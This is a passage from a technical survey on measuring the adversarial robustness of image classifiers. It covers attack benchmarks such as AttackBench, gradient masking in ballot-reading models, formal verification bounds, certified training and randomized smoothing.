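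The user sets the confidence margin κ. At κ = 0, the attack meets its objective as soon as a wrong label's score equals the correct label's. A larger κ requires the wrong label's score to be higher by that amount, which usually takes a larger perturbation, so distances measured with a large κ tend to overstate r(x).

The Fast Minimum-Norm attack keeps a separate radius for each image and adjusts it during a single run, with no need for the weight c. After each gradient step, it projects the perturbation onto the current radius and checks the predicted label. It shrinks the radius towards the size of the smallest successful perturbation so far if the label is wrong, and enlarges the radius if the label is still correct. The adjustments become smaller as the run continues.

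Scionis and colleagues applied the same idea to Auto-PGD in 2026. Their version calculates its starting radius with the linear formula for r(x), using the gradient in place of the weights, so the first radius is an estimate of the distance to the boundary. The step size changes in proportion to the radius, which removes the mismatch between step size and threshold. A single run replaces separate attacks at different thresholds.

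These attacks still depend on the user's settings. A poor starting radius wastes steps getting to the right range. A search over c or ε stops at some tolerance, and its result can be too large by that amount. The query budget, which limits how many times the attack can run the model forwards or backwards, affects every method. Most implementations of the Carlini-Wagner attack take 10,000 steps by default in each of several runs, so a tester who allows far fewer is running a weaker version of the attack.

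### How AttackBench compares attacks

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared both kinds of attack on the same scale in *AttackBench*. They tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 models, and a selection of them on four ImageNet models. Each implementation could make at most 2,000 queries per image, counting forward and backward passes separately. When an attack reached this limit, the software hid the gradients and returned the smallest successful perturbation found so far. Many attack programs return the last perturbation instead, which may be worse.

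For fixed-threshold attacks, Cinà and colleagues searched for the smallest ε at which the attack succeeds. In ℓ∞ the search starts at 1/255. It doubles ε after a failure or halves it after a success until it has one value at which the attack fails and one at which it succeeds, then repeatedly tests the midpoint between them. The search tries ten thresholds, with about 200 queries, or 100 gradient steps, for each.

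The search becomes less precise as the answer gets farther from the starting value. In units of 1/255, an attack that needs ε = 6.3 fails at 1, 2 and 4 and succeeds at 8. The remaining six tries narrow the interval between 4 and 8 to a width of 1/16 of a unit. If the attack needs ε = 100, the search takes eight tries to reach 128, and the last two can only narrow the interval to 16 units. The method also assumes that an attack that succeeds at one threshold succeeds at every larger one. If an attack overshoots at large thresholds, the search can end up in the wrong interval.

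To score an attack, Cinà and colleagues compare it with the smallest perturbation that any attack in the benchmark found for each image. These best-known distances give a curve that reaches zero at some threshold T. If A is the model's accuracy on unaltered images,

score = (A · T − area under the attack's curve) / (A · T − area under the best-known curve)

with both areas measured up to T. Suppose a model classifies three images correctly and the best-known distances are 2, 4 and 6, so that T is 6 and the area is 4. An attack that finds distances of 3, 4 and 8 has an area of (3 + 4 + 6)/3 ≈ 4.33, because the area stops at 6. Its score is (6 − 4.33)/(6 − 4), or about 83%. The final score averages over the models. A score of 100% would mean that the attack matched the best-known result on every image that counts towards the score, but the true minimal distances may be smaller still.

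The table below gives some of the ℓ∞ results on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the share of images on which the attack succeeded with no limit on ε.

| Attack | Type | Score | Broken with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD | Fixed-threshold | 97.5% | 100% |
| PGD | Fixed-threshold | 93.2% | 100% |
| Fast gradient sign method | Fixed-threshold | 62.9% | 97.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner (weak implementations) | Minimum-norm | 62.5% | 86.2% |
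| Brendel-Bethge | Minimum-norm | 32.0% | 42.9% |

Searching over ε made Auto-PGD one of the best attacks for finding small ℓ∞ perturbations, although its designers had built it for a single threshold. It also matched the best minimum-norm attack in ℓ2, while minimum-norm attacks did best in ℓ0 and ℓ1. No attack scored 100% in any norm, so even the best attack in each norm missed some smaller perturbations that others found.

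The choice of software mattered as much as the choice of attack. For ℓ1 attacks on CIFAR-10, the original code for Auto-PGD scored 90.9%, while the version in the widely used Adversarial Robustness Toolbox library scored about 26%. By default, the library version makes five random starts instead of one, so it used up its queries before trying the smaller thresholds. For ℓ∞ attacks on ImageNet, two versions of Auto-PGD scored 97.0% and 39.1%. They use different loss functions by default, a difference that is crucial in the ballot-reading study below.

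Cinà and colleagues also noticed that none of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size. Doldo and colleagues, in contrast, found that Auto-PGD often does no better than PGD with a fixed step size, and sometimes does worse. But they ran long attacks at a single threshold, while AttackBench allows about 100 gradient steps at each threshold it tries. An adaptive step size probably helps most when the attack is limited to a few steps or when the tester hasn't tuned the step size for the threshold.

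A larger query budget can still improve strong attacks. Scionis and colleagues scored combinations of minimum-norm attacks in essentially the same way, but against their own set of best-known results. On one defended ImageNet model, the ℓ2 score rose from 96.7% with 4,000 queries to 98.4% with 12,000.

### Two checks on a curve

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), by Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, recommends checking that accuracy falls as ε grows and that it reaches zero when ε is unlimited. The first check works because robust accuracy never rises with ε. When ε is unlimited, an attacker can replace the image with a picture of something else, and any model that recognizes more than one class will then change its answer.

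When pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ threshold of ε = 1 places no limit on the attacker, who can turn any image into any other. At ε = 0.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The model can give only one answer to that grey image, so its robust accuracy can't exceed the share of test images with the label it gives that image. This share is 10% with ten equally common classes and 50% with two. A higher measured accuracy at this threshold means that the attack has failed.

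Several attacks in AttackBench fail the second check. The Brendel-Bethge attack failed on 57% of the CIFAR-10 images even with no limit on how much it could change them, and the weak Carlini-Wagner implementations failed on 14%. The cause may be a programming error, an unsuitable search or too few queries. A tester who relied on one of these attacks alone would overstate the model's robustness.

### Rising accuracy in ballot-reading models

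Mahmood and colleagues found a clear failure of both checks. They trained classifiers on greyscale images of 40 × 50 pixels to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a paper ballot. They then attacked each model with Auto-PGD in ℓ∞ at thresholds from 4/255 to 255/255, using 500 filled and 500 blank bubbles that the model had classified correctly.

They used two loss functions. Cross-entropy, the usual choice, depends on the probabilities that the model assigns to the two labels. The alternative uses the difference between the model's two raw scores, before it converts them to probabilities. The table shows attack accuracy for four of the models, all trained on a data set that included borderline marks:

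| Model and loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 49.2% | 2.0% | 0% | 45.3% |
| VGG-16, score difference | 100% | 100% | 49.5% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| ResNet-20, score difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SimpleCNN, cross-entropy | 100% | 82.5% | 50.0% | 49.8% | 49.8% | 50.0% |
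| SimpleCNN, score difference | 100% | 82.4% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Twins, cross-entropy | 24.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Twins, score difference | 1.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With cross-entropy, the accuracy of VGG-16, a convolutional network, was 0 at 64/255 but 45.3% at 255/255. Its robust accuracy at 255/255 must also be zero, because the attack at 64/255 fooled the model on every image, and all of those perturbations are also within 255/255. A limit of 255/255 also lets the attacker turn a blank bubble into a filled one, which the model correctly reads as filled even though the original label is blank. The 45.3% therefore consists entirely of images for which the attack failed to find a perturbation that works.

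Mahmood and colleagues traced the problem to gradients that were rounded to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss depends on the difference between the model's probabilities and the correct answer. For one filled example, ResNet-20 gave raw scores of 49.2 for "filled" and −48.6 for "blank". The probability of "blank" was then about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, which the calculation rounded to zero, leaving a probability of exactly 1 for "filled". The difference from the correct answer was therefore zero, which made the gradient zero. PGD moves each coordinate according to the sign of its gradient, so it had no direction to move in. For a similar example with scores of 18.5 and −18.1, the gradient was small but not zero, so the attack could proceed.

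The difference between the raw scores doesn't vanish in this way, because the scores aren't converted to probabilities. When Mahmood and colleagues used this difference as the loss instead, the accuracy of all six of their models fell steadily as ε increased and reached zero at 255/255. They counted zero gradients for SimpleCNN and ResNet-20 but not for VGG-16, so the evidence for the cause is less direct for that model, although changing only the loss function removed the rise there too. One likely reason for the rise is that Auto-PGD takes longer steps at larger thresholds, which can carry it into regions where the model is so confident that the gradient disappears.

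The same problem can also produce a flat accuracy curve. A ResNet-20 model trained only on clearly filled and clearly blank bubbles kept 100% accuracy at every threshold, including 255/255, when the attack used cross-entropy. In a separate PGD test, the gradient was zero at the first step for all 1,000 bubbles. When the attack used the score difference instead, accuracy was 92.1% at 32/255, 50.0% at 64/255 and zero at 255/255. A check for rising accuracy would miss the flat curve, and only the test with unlimited ε detects the problem.

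SimpleCNN, a small convolutional network, has about 50% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack at both 16/255 and 32/255, but for different reasons. At 16/255, the attack made the network label every blank bubble as filled but didn't change the label of any filled bubble, and the score-difference loss gave the same result. At 32/255, cross-entropy left accuracy at 49.8%, while the score difference reduced it to zero, so the cross-entropy attack is known to have failed only at this threshold.

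Accuracy can also rise because the attack was designed for different conditions. Mahmood and colleagues printed and scanned the altered blank bubbles to test the attacks on paper. ResNet-20 classified 96.2% of them correctly at 16/255, 99.6% at 32/255 and 80.4% at 64/255. The attack used the score difference, which had worked on the digital images, but did not account for printer and scanner noise.

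### What a sweep can establish

A sweep of thresholds can prove that a model is vulnerable. An attack that succeeds at one threshold also counts as a success at every larger one, so accuracy under attack should not rise with the threshold. Where it does, testers can correct the curve by counting each image as broken at every threshold from the size of its smallest successful perturbation upwards. This lowers the VGG-16 figure from 45.3% to zero, and the ResNet-20 cross-entropy figures at 8/255 and above to 16.8% or less.

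The correction can't add errors that no attack in the sweep found. It wouldn't change the other ResNet-20 model's flat 100% curve, and it would barely change SimpleCNN's 49.8% at 32/255, where the true figure is zero. A curve can also pass both checks and still be wrong. Twins, a vision transformer, had an accuracy of 24.3% at 4/255 under cross-entropy and zero from 8/255 onwards, which looks normal. With the score difference, its accuracy at 4/255 was 1.1%.

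Even if every attack in a sweep fails at some threshold, only a proof can show that the model is safe there. VGG-16 kept 100% accuracy at 8/255 with both losses, but both attacks used the same search method, and a different one might find errors.

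## Verification experiments that vary the threshold

Verified error rises with ε for two reasons. The larger permitted region may contain an input that the network misclassifies, and the verifier's estimate of the network's possible outputs becomes less precise even if the region contains no such input. A curve of verified error against ε therefore combines the model's actual errors with cases where the model is robust but the verifier can't prove it.

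### Interval bounds

A classifier with one input number x and two ReLU units is enough to show both effects. Suppose its margin, the correct label's score minus the highest other score, is

g(x) = 0.3 + ReLU(x + 0.2) − 2 · ReLU(x − 0.2)

The clean input is x = 0, where the margin g(x) is 0.5, and the classifier makes an error wherever g(x) ≤ 0. The unit P = ReLU(x + 0.2) is active above x = −0.2, and the unit Q = ReLU(x − 0.2) is active above x = 0.2. The margin is therefore flat at 0.3 up to x = −0.2, rises to 0.7 at x = 0.2, and then falls steadily to zero at x = 0.9, so the minimal distance from the clean input to an error is 0.9.

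Interval bound propagation, the simplest verification method, computes the lowest and highest value each unit can take, layer by layer. If x lies between −ε and ε, the input to P lies between 0.2 − ε and 0.2 + ε, and the input to Q lies between −0.2 − ε and −0.2 + ε. Up to ε = 0.2, both units are stable, meaning that P is always on and Q is always off. The margin is then 0.5 + x, and the interval method finds its exact minimum, 0.5 − ε.

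Above ε = 0.2, P and Q are unstable, meaning that each is on for some permitted inputs and off for others. P can be as low as 0 and Q as high as ε − 0.2, so the lower bound on the margin becomes

0.3 + 0 − 2(ε − 0.2) = 0.7 − 2ε

This is positive only below ε = 0.35, so intervals prove safety over less than half of the true distance. The bound is too pessimistic because it combines the lowest value of P with the highest value of Q. No single input produces both, since P is lowest at the left end of the range and Q is highest at the right end.

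### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation avoids part of this mistake by keeping track of how each unit depends on x. It encloses every unstable unit in a triangle, as in the method of Wong and Kolter. For Q, the upper edge of the triangle is the straight line from 0 at x = −ε to ε − 0.2 at x = ε. For P, the lower edges are 0 and x + 0.2. The lowest margin that these edges allow occurs at x = −0.2 and equals

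0.3 − (ε − 0.2)² / ε

This stays positive up to ε ≈ 0.64. The table compares both bounds with the true lowest margin:

| ε | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True lowest margin | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.12 | −0.06 | −0.34 |
| Intervals | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.30 | −0.70 | −1.30 |

Between ε = 0.3 and ε = 0.5, the true lowest margin doesn't change, but both bounds fall. The triangle around Q has area (ε² − 0.04)/2, which grows from 0.025 at ε = 0.3 to 0.16 at ε = 0.6, and all of the added area consists of outputs that Q can't produce.

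In a deeper network, the overly wide ranges from one layer become the inputs to the next, so more units appear unstable and need triangles, which makes verification slower and less precise. The method in *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) solves a small optimization problem for every ReLU whose input range includes zero. A faster variant solves it for only a fraction of these units and uses coarser interval bounds for the rest.

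### Exact search by branch and bound

Branch and bound removes the remaining error by splitting the problem into cases. At ε = 0.8, intervals and linear relaxation both fail on the example. The verifier can then split on the state of Q:

- If Q is off, x is at most 0.2 and the margin is 0.3 + P, which is at least 0.3.
- If Q is on, x lies between 0.2 and 0.8. P must then be on too, so the margin is exactly 0.9 − x, which is at least 0.1.

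Both cases are safe, so the classifier is safe at ε = 0.8. The same split proves safety for every ε below 0.9. At ε = 0.9, the case with Q on leads to x = 0.9, which is a real error.

One split was enough here, but the number of cases can double with each unstable ReLU. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) explains that an exact verifier may have to examine on the order of 2ᵁ cases for a network with U unstable ReLUs, which is about a thousand cases for ten and a billion for thirty. The verifier usually examines far fewer cases because it first tries a relaxation on each one and splits only where that fails.

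Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, studied whether a verifier can reuse its work when ε changes. They wrote the network as a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables, here the on-off states of the ReLUs, must be whole numbers. The threshold appears only in the constraint that keeps each input coordinate within ε of its original value. Everything the solver has already proved still holds if ε shrinks, but if ε grows, earlier bounds may fail and the solver may have to reopen closed cases. Reusing earlier work still saved time in most of their tests.

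Bosman and colleagues also note that running time tends to become prohibitive close to the decision boundary, where the answer changes from safe to unsafe. In the example, the lowest margin at ε = 0.89 is only 0.01, so almost any imprecision makes the proof fail. At ε = 2, every input from 0.9 to 2 is an error, and the search can stop at the first one it finds. Verification time can therefore rise with ε and then fall.

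### A gradient attack on the same example

A gradient attack that starts at x = 0 never finds the error, whatever the threshold. The margin increases to the right of 0, so the attack moves left to reduce it. Past −0.2, the margin is flat at 0.3, so the gradient is zero and the attack stops. Attack accuracy on this input is therefore 100% even at ε = 100.

Random starting points help only if ε exceeds 0.9 and a start lands to the right of 0.2, where the margin slopes down towards the error. At ε = 1, 40% of starts land there, so an attack with five random starts misses the error about 8% of the time. Intervals and linear relaxation both return "unknown" at this threshold, and only branch and bound reliably finds the error.

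### Weak models and weak proofs

If a test set consisted of this one input, its verified error would jump from 0 to 100% at ε = 0.35 with intervals, at about 0.64 with linear relaxation, and at 0.9 with branch and bound. Only the jump at 0.9 reflects a change in what an attacker can do. A reader who saw only the interval result could not tell that the classifier is safe at 0.5.

The paper on graph neural networks describes a "robustness cliff", a sudden drop in verified results, between ε = 0.02 and ε = 0.05 for a model that predicts voltages in a power grid. It concludes that the model's predictions become unreliable when inputs change by more than about 2% of their range. However, the results at each threshold are shares of cases verified and cases left unknown, and the method over-approximates what the network can output. The cliff therefore shows where the method can no longer prove robustness,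 and the model may or may not fail there.

*FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to partly separate the two causes. Its verifier, FocusBranch, uses the ℓ0 norm, so ε is the number of pixels an attacker may change, each to any valid value. A 28 × 28 image has about 80 million possible sets of three pixels and 2.4 trillion sets of five. FocusBranch can bound all the sets with one calculation because, for a linear function, the worst effect of changing ε pixels is the sum of the ε largest single-pixel effects. If this bound is too loose, the verifier splits the problem, either by fixing one of the changed pixels or by requiring some of them to lie within smaller groups. As a last resort, it fixes all ε pixels and calls an exact solver.

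Deng and colleagues tested 13 networks on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, with a limit of 30 minutes per image for all but the largest network. They first removed every image with a known error within ε, found either by running an attack or in earlier work. Of the remaining images, FocusBranch verified 99.8% at ε = 3, 98.8% at ε = 4 and 86.6% at ε = 5. Combining their counts for individual networks gives 56.8% at ε = 6.

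Because the candidates exclude known errors, these percentages measure the verifier more than the networks. Eleven of the networks were small enough for tests at all four thresholds, with 100 images each. Counting all 1,100 results, including the excluded images, gives:

| Pixels the attacker may change | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known error | 14.5% | 22.8% | 32.7% | 41.3% |
| Proved safe | 85.5% | 76.3% | 58.3% | 33.4% |
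| Neither | 0% | 0.9% | 9.0% | 25.4% |

Verified error rises from 14.5% to 66.6% as ε goes from 3 to 6. About half of that rise comes from images where the attack succeeded, so it reflects real weakness in the networks. The other half comes from images where the attack failed but the verifier didn't prove the image safe. FocusBranch would settle every image given unlimited time, so each of these either hit the time limit or has an error that the attack missed.

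The threshold also determined whether FocusBranch looked better than its strongest rival. On these 11 networks, both verified every candidate at ε = 3, but at ε = 5 FocusBranch verified 87% of candidates and the rival 51%. Verification time also grew quickly with the threshold. On one small fully connected network, FocusBranch's average rose from under 0.1 seconds at ε = 3 to 0.5, 5.4 and 53.5 seconds at ε = 4, 5 and 6. These averages cover only the images it verified, so they understate the growth.

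### When the verifier runs out of time or memory

Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, tested a more demanding property. They asked whether any two inputs within ε of each other could get different labels anywhere in a large input region, rather than only around individual test inputs. Their stricter rule counts such a pair if the network is confident in at least one of the two predictions, while the weaker rule requires confidence in both.

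Their verifier follows two nearby inputs through the network together. It represents the possible values at each layer as a zonotope, a shape with a centre and a set of directions in which a point can move a limited distance. Stable ReLUs need no approximation, but each unstable one adds a direction to cover the approximation error. With a larger ε, the two runs can differ more, and the verifier has to split the problem more often.

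One of the networks recognizes human activities from 561 sensor readings, scaled from −1 to 1, and has 500 ReLUs. With a limit of two hours and 32 GB of memory, the results were:

| Confidence required | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.001, one confident | Proved | Proved | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| ε = 0.01, one confident | Out of memory | Out of memory | Timed out | Timed out | Proved |
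| ε = 0.001, both confident | Proved | Proved | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| ε = 0.01, both confident | Error found | Timed out | Timed out | Proved | Proved |

At ε = 0.001, every proof took less than 13 seconds. At ε = 0.01, six of the ten attempts ran out of time or memory. The attempt that ran out of memory at confidence 0.6 could never have produced a proof, because the pair of inputs found at 0.6 under the weaker rule also violates the stricter one. At 0.7 and 0.8, these results don't show whether the network has an error.

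Verification time depends on network size as well as ε. On a network with only seven hidden ReLUs, raising ε from 0.001 to 0.1 increased the verification time under the stricter rule from 1.34 to 1.45 seconds. Seven ReLUs allow at most 128 on-off patterns at any threshold.

### Searching for the largest provable ε

A verifier can also search for the largest ε at which it can prove an input safe, usually with a binary search. This certified radius depends on the verifier and its time limit as well as on the model. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) compares several verifiers this way, with limits on each step and on the whole search. Some of them couldn't prove anything beyond a trivial perturbation in the time allowed, so their near-zero radii don't show that the networks were fragile.

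Verifiers can prove very different distances for the same model. Chen and colleagues measured ℓ∞ distances for a set of decision trees trained to resist attacks on MNIST. The average exact distance was 0.264. Their own verifier proved an average of 0.253, but a standard linear relaxation proved only 0.019. Because the exact method and the relaxation were slow, their averages cover 50 images instead of 500.

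Wang, Sprinkle and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness Verification for Knowledge-Based Logic of Risky Driving Scenes*, applied the same tree verifier to models that predict whether a road accident caused injury or death. They used crash records from four US states and varied the verifier's settings:

| State | Average radius, search from 0.3 | Average radius, search from 0.5 | Average radius, no search (ε = 0.3) | Verified error at 0.3 |
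|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 77% |
| Maryland | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 40% |
| Washington | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 44% |
| Arizona | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 49% |

The starting ε made no visible difference to the average radius, because the search then adjusted it. Turning the search off cut the average by more than two thirds, although the models were no less robust. Without a search, each input scores 0.3 if the proof succeeds and 0 if it fails, so the average is 0.3 times the share of successful proofs. For Maryland, that is 0.3 × 60%, or 0.18.

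Verified error also barely changed when the starting ε went from 0.3 to 0.5, but for a different reason. The software computes verified error at the starting ε, so the threshold did change. Maryland's figure rose by one point and the others stayed the same, so almost no inputs had a certified radius between 0.3 and 0.5. This is probably because the crash records consist largely of categories coded as whole numbers. On images, where distances vary more smoothly, the same change could raise verified error a great deal.

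### Certified training

Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, can make the network hard to attack, but verifiers usually can't prove much about its robustness. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) trained an MNIST network this way that kept 98.97% accuracy under attack at ℓ∞ 0.1. They list its certified accuracy as about zero because the verifier couldn't certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Ten images are a small sample, and a verifier that could certify 20% of the test set would still fail on all ten about one time in nine. The true error at 0.1 could be close to 1%, although the reported verified error is nearly 100%.

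Certified training avoids this problem by training the network to be easy to verify. The basic version, interval bound propagation (IBP), computes interval bounds for each training image at the training ε and trains on the worst scores those bounds allow. The network learns weights for which few units are unstable and the intervals are nearly exact. This restricts the weights severely, so the network also loses accuracy on clean images.

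Newer methods loosen that restriction. CROWN-IBP uses linear relaxation for the final bounds. SABR computes intervals only for a small box around a point found by an attack. TAPS uses intervals for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest, since interval errors grow rapidly with depth, and STAPS combines TAPS with SABR's small box. MTL-IBP adds an attack loss and an interval loss:

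L = (1 − τ) · L_attack + τ · L_interval

where τ sets the weight of the interval loss. Except for IBP and CROWN-IBP, these methods no longer train on a guaranteed bound, so the proof has to come from a verifier afterwards.

Mao and colleagues built CTBench, a software library and benchmark, to compare the methods under the same conditions. They also ran three verifiers on the same CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255. The results for three of the training methods show how much depends on the verifier:

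| Training method | Certified by intervals | Certified by linear relaxation | Certified by branch and bound | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.2% | 54.6% | 56.0% | 56.1% |
| SABR | 12.1% | 44.8% | 63.6% | 65.6% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.6% | 23.3% | 64.4% | 67.7% |

The IBP network has a much lower verified error than the MTL-IBP network when both are verified with interval bounds, but a higher one with branch and bound. At the same threshold, the MTL-IBP network's verified error is 99.4% with interval bounds and 35.6% with branch and bound. Its accuracy under attack shows that its true robust error is at least 32.3%.

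The choice between two strong verifiers matters much less. Mao and colleagues compared two branch-and-bound verifiers on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. One succeeded where the other failed on 15 images at a threshold of 2/255 and on 9 images at 8/255.

### The training ε and the test ε

A network can be trained at a different ε from the one used to test it. Mao and colleagues trained every network at 0.2 for tests on MNIST at 0.1. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, they tried training thresholds of up to 1.5 times the test value and chose 3/255 for SABR and STAPS and 2/255 for the other methods. For MNIST at 0.3 and CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they trained at the test threshold. A training ε above the test ε probably leaves some room for error on new images, but a much larger one reduces accuracy too much.

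On CIFAR-10, the IBP network trained for 8/255 classifies 48.5% of clean images correctly, so its robust accuracy at 2/255 can't be higher than that. The IBP network trained for 2/255 has a certified accuracy of 56.0% at 2/255. Training for the larger threshold therefore made the network less robust at the smaller one, and the same comparison holds for all six methods. This makes certified accuracy at 8/255 a poor guide to what a network trained for 2/255 could achieve.

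Training a new network for each threshold also changes how verification time depends on ε. On MNIST, verifying the test set took 6 to 15 times as long at ε = 0.3 as at ε = 0.1. On CIFAR-10, verification took less time at ε = 8/255 than at ε = 2/255 for every method, although the two sets of tests ran on different hardware. The networks trained for 8/255 have tighter interval bounds, and attacks can rule out many more images before the slow search begins.

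### How the ranking of methods changes

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, used the CTBench library to test a new method called AD-CERT. It trains one network to match the outputs of another that has already learned to resist attacks, and adds an interval loss so that a verifier can prove the result. They also list results for SortNet, a network designed so that no output can change by more than the ℓ∞ size of the perturbation. The certified accuracies are:

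| Method | MNIST 0.1 | MNIST 0.3 | CIFAR-10 2/255 | CIFAR-10 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 98.26% | 93.80% | 55.99% | 35.28% |
| CROWN-IBP | 98.21% | 93.90% | 57.11% | 32.59% |
| SABR | 98.40% | 93.68% | 63.61% | 35.34% |
| TAPS | 98.52% | 93.95% | 61.27% | 35.25% |
| STAPS | 98.47% | 93.64% | 64.21% | 35.11% |
| MTL-IBP | 98.37% | 93.90% | 64.41% | 35.41% |
| AD-CERT | 98.53% | 93.98% | 65.08% | 35.84% |
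| SortNet | 98.14% | 93.40% | 56.94% | 40.39% |

Each column contains different networks, trained for that column's threshold. A change in ranking between columns therefore means that the order of the training methods changed, not that the robustness curves of two fixed networks cross.

On CIFAR-10, MTL-IBP beats IBP by 8.4 points at 2/255 but by only 0.1 at 8/255. The best settings for the newer methods explain much of this drop. MTL-IBP gives the interval loss a weight of 0.01 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. SABR's box extends 0.3/255 in each direction at the smaller threshold and 5.6/255 at the larger one. At large thresholds, the newer methods have to become more like IBP to produce networks that a verifier can handle, and they lose most of their advantage.

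CROWN-IBP leads IBP by 1.1 points at 2/255 but trails it by 2.7 at 8/255. Mao and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds, and the averages show the same reversal. The other five CTBench methods are too close to rank at 8/255. Their averages over the three seeds lie between 34.9% and 35.3%, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.6 points. STAPS has the highest average of the five but the lowest result in the table. Networks with similar totals can still differ widely in which images are certified. At 8/255, 2,526 of the 10,000 images are certified for at least one of the six CTBench networks but not for all six.

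On MNIST, all six CTBench methods are within about 0.3 points of each other at both thresholds. Averaged over three seeds, SABR leads IBP by 0.17 points at 0.1 and trails it by 0.18 at 0.3. Careful tuning of the older methods makes a bigger difference. In earlier papers, the best newer method beat IBP by 0.52 points at 0.3, but when Mao and colleagues tuned every method the same way, the lead fell to 0.15. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the same tuning reduced MTL-IBP's lead only from 10.4 points to 8.4.

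AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy of the ReLU networks at all four thresholds, but on MNIST it leads by only one image in 10,000 at 0.1 and three at 0.3. On CIFAR-10, the next best method is CC-DIST, which also learns from an attack-trained network. AD-CERT beats CC-DIST's published results by 0.5 points at 2/255 and 0.3 at 8/255. When Melis and colleagues retrained CC-DIST in their own setup, it reached 59.8% at 2/255 instead of the published 64.6%, which widened AD-CERT's lead to 5.4 points. They acknowledge that more tuning might narrow this gap.

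SortNet's ranking depends most clearly on the threshold. On CIFAR-10, it trails AD-CERT by 8.1 points at 2/255 but leads it by 4.6 points at 8/255, so a paper that tested only one of these thresholds could present SortNet as weak or as the best available method, depending on which one it tested.

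## Guarantees that depend on the level of added random noise

Verifiers that follow a network layer by layer scale poorly to large networks. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem because it uses only the network's outputs. It classifies many copies of an input, each with different random noise added, and returns the most common class. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the guarantee that most later work uses and applied it to full-size ImageNet photographs, which other certified defences could not handle at the time.

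The noise is Gaussian, with an independent random number of mean 0 and standard deviation σ added to each coordinate. If f is the original network, or base classifier, the smoothed classifier g is

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(f(x + noise) = c)

The guarantee covers g. The base classifier f may still be easy to attack.

### The difference between σ and ε

The defender chooses σ, the amount of noise to add, while ε is the size of the attack to be resisted. Changing σ changes the classifier and its predictions, whereas changing ε only changes the distance at which the same classifier is tested. Developers often retrain the base classifier for each σ because a network trained only on clean images tends to misclassify noisy ones.

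A "noise level of 0.25" in a paper on smoothing is the σ of the random noise, not a noise threshold, and the two differ greatly in scale. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical ℓ2 length of σ√n, or about 14, while the perturbations that smoothing can certify at this σ are shorter than 1. Random noise can be this much longer because it does far less harm than a worst-case change of the same length, as Fawzi and colleagues showed for linear classifiers.

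### The certified radius

For an input whose majority class has a probability of at least p, with p above one half, the certified radius in ℓ2 is

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the bell curve. It gives 0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90% and 2.33 for 99%.

To see why this holds, suppose the base classifier answers "cat" for 90% of the noisy copies at σ = 0.5. An attacker who shifts the image by δ shifts the whole cloud of copies with it. Cohen and colleagues asked which base classifier, of all those that answer "cat" 90% of the time, would lose the most "cat" answers after the shift. It is one with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For 90% of the cloud to lie on the "cat" side, this boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations from the image, a distance of 0.64. After the shift, the share of "cat" answers is

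Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

A shift of 0.3 lowers the share of "cat" answers to 75%, and a shift of 0.64 lowers it to 50%, at which point "cat" can lose its majority. Every other base classifier keeps at least as large a share, so the guarantee holds for any network.

If p is all we know, no larger radius can be guaranteed, because the base classifier might have that flat boundary. For a two-class linear classifier, R equals the minimal distance whatever the value of σ. For other classifiers, R can be far too small. Cohen and colleagues constructed a case in which g gives the same answer everywhere, so no attack can succeed, but R is arbitrarily close to zero.

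The formula also assumes a single rival class gets all the remaining votes. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that a version using the runner-up's probability can certify an input even when p is below one half. With 45% for the top class and 20% for the runner-up, that version gives a radius of 0.36σ, while the simpler formula gives none. The difference matters most at large σ, where votes tend to scatter over many classes.

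### Sampling and the chance of a false guarantee

Nobody can compute p, the probability that a neural network assigns a noisy copy of the input to the majority class, exactly, so testers estimate it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the majority class, then counted how often the network chose that class on 100,000 new copies. From that count they calculated a lower confidence bound on the probability and used the bound in place of p. If the bound doesn't exceed one half, the method abstains.

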